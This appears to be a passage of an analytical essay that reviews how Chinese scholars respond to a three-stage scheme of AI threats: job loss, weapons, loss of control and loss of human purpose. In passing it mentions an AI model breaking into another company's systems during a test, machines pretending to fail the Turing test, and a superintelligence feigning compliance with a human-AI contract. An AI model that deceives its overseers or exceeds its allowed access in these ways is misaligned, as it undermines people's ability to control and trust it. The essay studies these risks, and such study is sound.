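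Guanchao bases the human role on responsibility. People should set the aims, decide which losses are acceptable and answer for what cannot be undone, because they have to live with the consequences. An algorithm can work out which operation is most likely to succeed, but it will not be left ill if the operation fails. Neither will the surgeon, so the example shows why patients should decide, not why humans in general should. Guanchao can reply that a surgeon, unlike an algorithm, can at least take the blame.

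Guanchao thinks people need to be able to ask what a system left out, propose other options and, above all, refuse. Requiring a person to approve the decision is not enough, because if the system has defined the problem, filtered the information, produced the options and ranked the risks, the person who clicks "approve" decides very little. Guanchao thinks people lose the ability to refuse first, and that this loss is the hardest to notice.

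In *如果AI代替我们来思考* (If AI Thinks for Us), *People's Daily* journalist Wang Meihua (2026) grants that the abacus, the calculator and the search engine all spared people mental labour. But Wang argues that generative AI takes over composing and reasoning, and that students who skip the struggle with a hard book or problem do not develop the ability to think. Wang compares them to people who eat bread that others have chewed, which feeds them but builds no muscle. Wang also argues that AI can only recombine what people already know, which is the kind of reassurance Guanchao warned against. The point about learning does not depend on that claim, because a student who lets a brilliant tutor do all the exercises learns as little as one who relies on a bad tutor.

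If Wang Meihua and Guanchao are both right, people could lose control of AI even if it never rebelled. They would keep the formal power to overrule it but would no longer know when to use that power. The loss of purpose might then come before the loss of control and help to cause it. Jiang's scheme puts the two in the opposite order.

### Merging with machines

Jiang was answering Zhou Meijiang, who worked for an aerospace company, when he made his argument about identity. Zhou had asked why the panel kept setting humans and AI against each other, and suggested that the two could merge and evolve together. Jiang replied that some people already talked of a union that would turn humans into gods, but that once people had merged with machines, someone or something might manipulate their thoughts. He said that people's knowledge of themselves depends on memory, and that implanting memories was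 among the first things advocates of merging discussed. People with implanted memories might no longer know who they were, so merging could be just a way of being "gently eliminated" (温柔消灭).

The last step of Jiang's argument is the weakest. Patients with amnesia may not know who they are, but they still exist, and most people have a few false memories without becoming someone else. Jiang's conclusion follows more easily if memory makes a person who they are, as some philosophers have held since John Locke, and if the implants replace a large part of it. At the debate, however, he said only that people know themselves through memory.

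Han Shuifa (2019), a philosopher at Peking University, is much more hopeful about people changing their own nature. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* (Humanism in the Age of AI), Han finds popular opinion contradictory, because people deny that humans must change yet despair at the progress of AI. Han argues that humans also increase their intellectual powers as they build and improve AI, and that from now on they must consciously promote their own evolution. But Han acknowledges that a superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even destroy people.

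Han's view requires people to direct the change themselves, and Jiang's example shows how difficult that could be. Someone who takes a drug to improve their concentration can compare life before and after, and stop if they dislike the result. But a person with implanted memories would have to judge the change with a mind the implants had already altered, and might remember having always wanted them. If a company or government could write those memories, the person would also lose control to whoever ran the system, even if the machine followed every instruction.

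## How Chinese commentators responded to the scheme

Little evidence supports the description of Jiang's scheme as widely cited. Those known to have answered him publicly, such as Wei Hui and Lin Longnian at the Wenhui debate, addressed his arguments about jobs, weapons and control one at a time. Nobody on the panel discussed the three threats as a sequence.

Other Chinese writers discussed the same subject without mentioning Jiang, including Zhu, whose review of the dispute was published in the month of the debate. Yuan Wei's *人工智能：统治人类还是服务人类？* (Is AI to Rule or Serve Human Beings?) (2021) has 33 references, including Hawking, Kurzweil and Harari. Wang Qian and Zhang Wei's *从科学文化看人工智能发展的“可能”与“应当”* (The "Possible" and the "Ought" in AI Development) (2026) has 29. Neither cites Jiang. Both papers appeared in the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* (自然辩证法通讯), which publishes work on the history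 and philosophy of science, so Yuan, Wang and Zhang were more likely than most to know of him. Still, this is a small sample, and Jiang could have had many readers who never cited him, because he made most of these remarks in newspaper interviews and public lectures, which academics seldom cite.

Similar ideas in later work do not show his influence either, because the ideas are much older than he is. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", robots take over human work, governments use them as soldiers, people stop having children, and the robots rise up and kill almost everyone. The play contains all of Jiang's threats, though people lose their purpose before the rebellion.

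### Zhao Tingyang's near and far

The philosopher Zhao Tingyang also sorted the dangers by distance, in a paper titled 人工智能“革命”的“近忧”和“远虑” (The "Near Worries" and "Far Concerns" of the AI "Revolution"), published in the journal *哲学动态* (Philosophical Trends) in April 2018. The subtitle describes it as an analysis in ethics and ontology, the study of what exists. The two phrases in the title come from a saying of Confucius that people who give no thought to what is far off will soon have worries close at hand. In the saying, the far concern is a kind of foresight, and neglecting it causes the near worry, whereas in Jiang's timetable the near threats only come first.

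Yuan quotes one sentence from the paper, in which Zhao warns that AI could bring a 变天 (literally "a change in the sky", also used for a change of regime) that would be the irreparable end of humanity, or at least of human history. Zhao's title names only two categories of concern, so a threat like Jiang's medium-term one would have to fit into one of them. The end of humanity presumably belongs with the far concerns. The end of human history is milder but harder to place in Jiang's scheme, because people might still be alive but no longer decide what happens, which combines the loss of control and the loss of meaning that Jiang describes.

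Zhao later defined an "ontological event" as one powerful enough to change the structure of civilisation and the way people exist. The definition covers any change of that size, whenever it happens, so mass unemployment would qualify if it ended work as a way of life, even though Jiang counts it as a near-term threat.

### Yuan Wei on practice and ownership

Yuan, a Marxist scholar at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, denies that the medium-term threat exists. The argument goes like this:

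1. The fear that AI will rule people assumes that AI is a kind of person, with greater abilities than existing people.
2. What makes people human is practice (实践), which in Marxist theory means deliberately changing the world and being changed by it in turn.
3. Practice requires purpose, creativity and an awareness of what one is doing.
4. AI has none of these.
5. AI therefore cannot engage in practice, is not human, and cannot surpass people in every respect or rule them.

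Li Jie, an engineer at the University of Cincinnati, had made a shorter version of this argument to Liu in the 2015 article that quoted Jiang. Li said that AI runs on software, which cannot think for itself because people have to write it.

Yuan argues that AI lacks purpose, using Marx's remark that the worst architect is better than the best bee because the architect has already built the house in his head. AI, in Yuan's view, only carries out instructions. This was a reasonable description of most programs in 2021. By 2026, an AI agent could take a goal, plan the steps and change the plan when a step failed. The user still supplies the goal, so Yuan could say that the purpose is the user's. But the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test did something its makers had not intended, so people may lose control of an AI even if its purpose comes from them.

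Yuan's claim about creativity has held up less well. Yuan writes that AI cannot use any method outside its algorithm, and that a deep-learning system needs a new algorithm for each new setting. In 2016, AlphaGo had already played a move against Lee Sedol that professionals at first took for a mistake, because hardly any human would have chosen it. AI systems now prove theorems that no mathematician had proved, and a single model can do many kinds of work. Yuan could correctly reply that all this still comes from an algorithm, but then the premise no longer limits what AI can do.

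On awareness, Yuan relies on the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" thought experiment. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a room and answering written questions in Chinese by following English rules for matching the characters. People outside think he understands the language. Philosophers still disagree about what this proves, and nothing AI did in 2026 settles the question. But the example does not support Yuan's conclusion, because Searle's answers are as good as a native speaker's. The same method could also produce orders in Chinese, whether or not anyone in the room understood them.

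The last step would fail even if the other premises were true. A pandemic has no purpose, creativity or self-awareness, yet people can still lose control of it, and Jiang's medium-term threat requires only that loss of control. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun argue that AI's present bottlenecks are solvable in principle, although they deny that systems like ChatGPT could be general intelligence.

Yuan takes the near-term threats much more seriously. Yuan expects AI to put more people out of work than earlier machines did, because it replaces some mental as well as physical labour, and warns that AI weapons, perhaps combined with nuclear ones, could lead humanity to destroy itself. Yuan blames capitalism for both threats and, like Liu Haijun, expects public ownership to turn lost jobs into free time. Yuan thinks the risks that remained under socialism would be small and controllable.

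Ownership helps to explain who loses from automation, but it explains war less well. Yuan traces war to conflicts between capitalist states, but Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries were socialist and had nuclear weapons. Public ownership does not prevent accidents either. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (From Two-Stage Control to Four-Stage Avoidance), Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, uses the Chernobyl disaster, which happened at a reactor owned by a socialist state, as the model for a catastrophic AI accident.

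The Marxist legal scholar Feng Xiang also warned of a machine rebellion, in a Wenhui lecture of April 2019, *人工智能让我们害怕什么？* (What Does AI Make Us Afraid Of?). Feng argued that people do not all share the same interests, so they will train machines in different values. The first principle of capitalist society is self-interest, Feng said, and a machine that learned it would pursue its own interests, which would be the beginning of humanity's destruction. Feng also doubted that machines would keep accepting human control once they surpassed people in many fields. Yuan and Feng both blame capitalism, but Yuan thinks the danger comes only from the owners, while Feng thinks the machines could learn to behave like the owners. Feng's version is more plausible for systems that learn from human behaviour, though a machine could also escape control without being selfish.

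### Xu Yingjin on science fiction films

Xu Yingjin, a philosopher at Fudan University, criticizes films as one source of such fears. In *阐释的偏差* (Deviations of Interpretation), Xu (2022) argues that films get AI wrong because they need characters the audience can care about. The mathematics of AI is almost impossible to show on screen, and no audience would sit through five minutes on neural networks, so screenwriters turn the AI into a character with a face and motives. Viewers readily accept such characters because people tend to attribute a mind to anything that looks slightly human.

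Xu lists three resulting errors. In films, AI usually has a human body, it can see the whole situation as a god would, and it easily talks and feels like a person.

The error about bodies hardly applies to Jiang, who had told Liu that an AI on the network would not need a body. His examples were the film *Eagle Eye* and the television series *Person of Interest*.

The error about knowledge is closer to Jiang's argument, since he imagined a "super-brain" on the network controlling hundreds or thousands of computers. Xu replies to such stories that computing power is not the same as knowledge. In *I, Robot*, as Xu tells it, the central computer decides to kill some people so that the rest can prosper. It treats everyone as a consumer of fixed resources and ignores the fact that people also produce things. Xu is right that this is bad economics, but the computer in the film acts on its mistaken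 conclusion anyway. An AI can therefore be dangerous even if it misunderstands the world.

Xu has the better argument about feelings, though it does not weaken Jiang's warning about control. Jiang told Liu that no unbridgeable gap separates intelligence from emotion, and that a chat program which helps customers relax cannot be completely ignorant of feelings. Xu points out that a machine can learn to recognise a happy face without being happy.

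In a paper published in August 2022, Xu wrote that the easy conversation between humans and machines in films such as *Her* was far beyond what the technology could do. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. Xu was describing the technology of the time and did not say that machines would never talk fluently, but the films were a better guide to how well machines would converse in the next few years.

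Jiang's defence, as he had told Liu, is that science fiction exists to question research. A story used this way only has to raise a possibility that researchers should check, even if it is inaccurate or improbable. Xu could still object that inaccurate stories make people check the wrong things. In 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a human face, although its conversation came from a kind of program that dates from the 1960s. Jiang is open to this objection when he uses a film as a diagram of how AI will develop, as he did with *Lucy*. At the Wenhui debate, however, it was Wei, the computer scientist, who drew a rule for research from two films.

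Xu also thinks films have exaggerated the fear of "killer robots". People would still choose where an autonomous drone flies and what it may attack, and its main targets would be tanks, artillery and radar stations. Xu cannot imagine an organisation wanting a weapon entirely outside human control. Jiang would probably agree, since people do not lose control on purpose. Jiang's argument about weapons at the debate also concerned rivalry between countries. Xu accepts that one country could gain too large an advantage, but warns against overstating this.

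### The discussion in 2025 and 2026

Chinese academics now study all of Jiang's concerns, though usually one or two at a time. The change is greatest for superintelligence, which Xu had treated as a subject for films. *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial superintelligence (ASI) as moving from science fiction into the real world. Yang Qingfeng, who works on the ethics of technology at Fudan, led the report for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference.

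In the earlier work *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*, Yang (2025) challenges an assumption behind Jiang's timetable, that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages on one continuous path. Many people see AI this way, much as Jiang did in 2015 when he went from weak to strong to superhuman AI. Yang instead compares the development of AI to a rock with cracks that have not yet split it. One crack is technical, where AI changes from a tool into an agent. Another is philosophical, where a superintelligent agent becomes a knower in its own right. The last is ontological and concerns what it means to exist alongside such an agent. If Yang is right, progress on today's tools is a poor guide to when the medium-term threat will arrive. Jiang could accept this, since he also said that breakthroughs come without warning.

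Yang and colleagues at Fudan call the danger from superintelligence a "spherical risk", borrowing from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who describes people as living inside shared spaces that shelter and shape them. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Yang's team thinks these levels miss a technology that changes the setting in which people live. They cite Zhao's idea of an ontological event in support, so Zhao's influence on their work is documented, but Jiang's is not. Their concept covers more than the EU's levels but is harder to apply, because a regulator can check whether a product falls into a listed category but can hardly measure a change in the structure of existence.

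Their remedy is a contract between humans and AI. Software would detect ethical conflicts as they arise, suspend the disputed action and refer it to people for a decision. The system would use a logic with four truth values instead of two. Such logics usually add "both" and "neither" to "true" and "false", which lets a program record that two rules contradict each other without choosing between them.

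A contract could work well for an AI that people can still stop, but it is not clear that it would help with one they cannot. The team notes that states which join an alliance out of necessity may leave once they are strong enough, and wants the contract to rest on something better. A superintelligence might be strong enough to leave any contract. It could also pretend to keep one, as the machines Jiang describes pretend to be unable to pass the Turing test.

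Other researchers treat loss of control as a safety engineering problem. Weng, whose work has state funding, proposes safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems, and wants to stop AI's harms from passing to later generations. Yao Xu and Zhang Ao (2024), in *人工智能生存性风险* (Existential Risks of AI), come closest to Jiang's scheme as a whole. They trace most present harms, including those to employment, to AI systems with the wrong goals. Unlike Jiang, they put the gravest danger last, saying that the final outcome could be human extinction.

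The near-term threats have more specialised literatures. Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues (2023), in *人工智能的国际安全挑战及其治理* (AI's International Security Challenges and Their Governance), compare proposals to copy older arms-control treaties, ban lethal autonomous weapons outright or set rules for how the technology develops. They expect none of these to prevail soon. On jobs, Caixin Global's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026) describes a phased impact that reaches knowledge workers first, rather than simple mass unemployment. It considers timing, as Jiang does, but rejects his conclusion.

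Wang Qian and Zhang Wei discuss meaning, starting from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's phrase "human use of human beings". They think machines cannot copy human intuition, so they dismiss the fear that AI will rule people as "deifying" it. But they warn that people who hand all their work to AI may lose the ability to run society and be unable to reverse the damage. They therefore treat a version of Jiang's long-term threat as a present concern, while rejecting the rebellion he expected to come before it.

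Their main example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Daoist text *Zhuangzi* who carves an ox so skilfully that the work nourishes his own life. They imagine a smart knife that cuts better than he does, and object that it would be expensive to build, supply with oxen and repair. That objection no longer applies if the knife becomes cheap. Cook Ding would still have a reason to go on carving, because the work is good for him, but that doesn't give his customers a reason to pay him for it.
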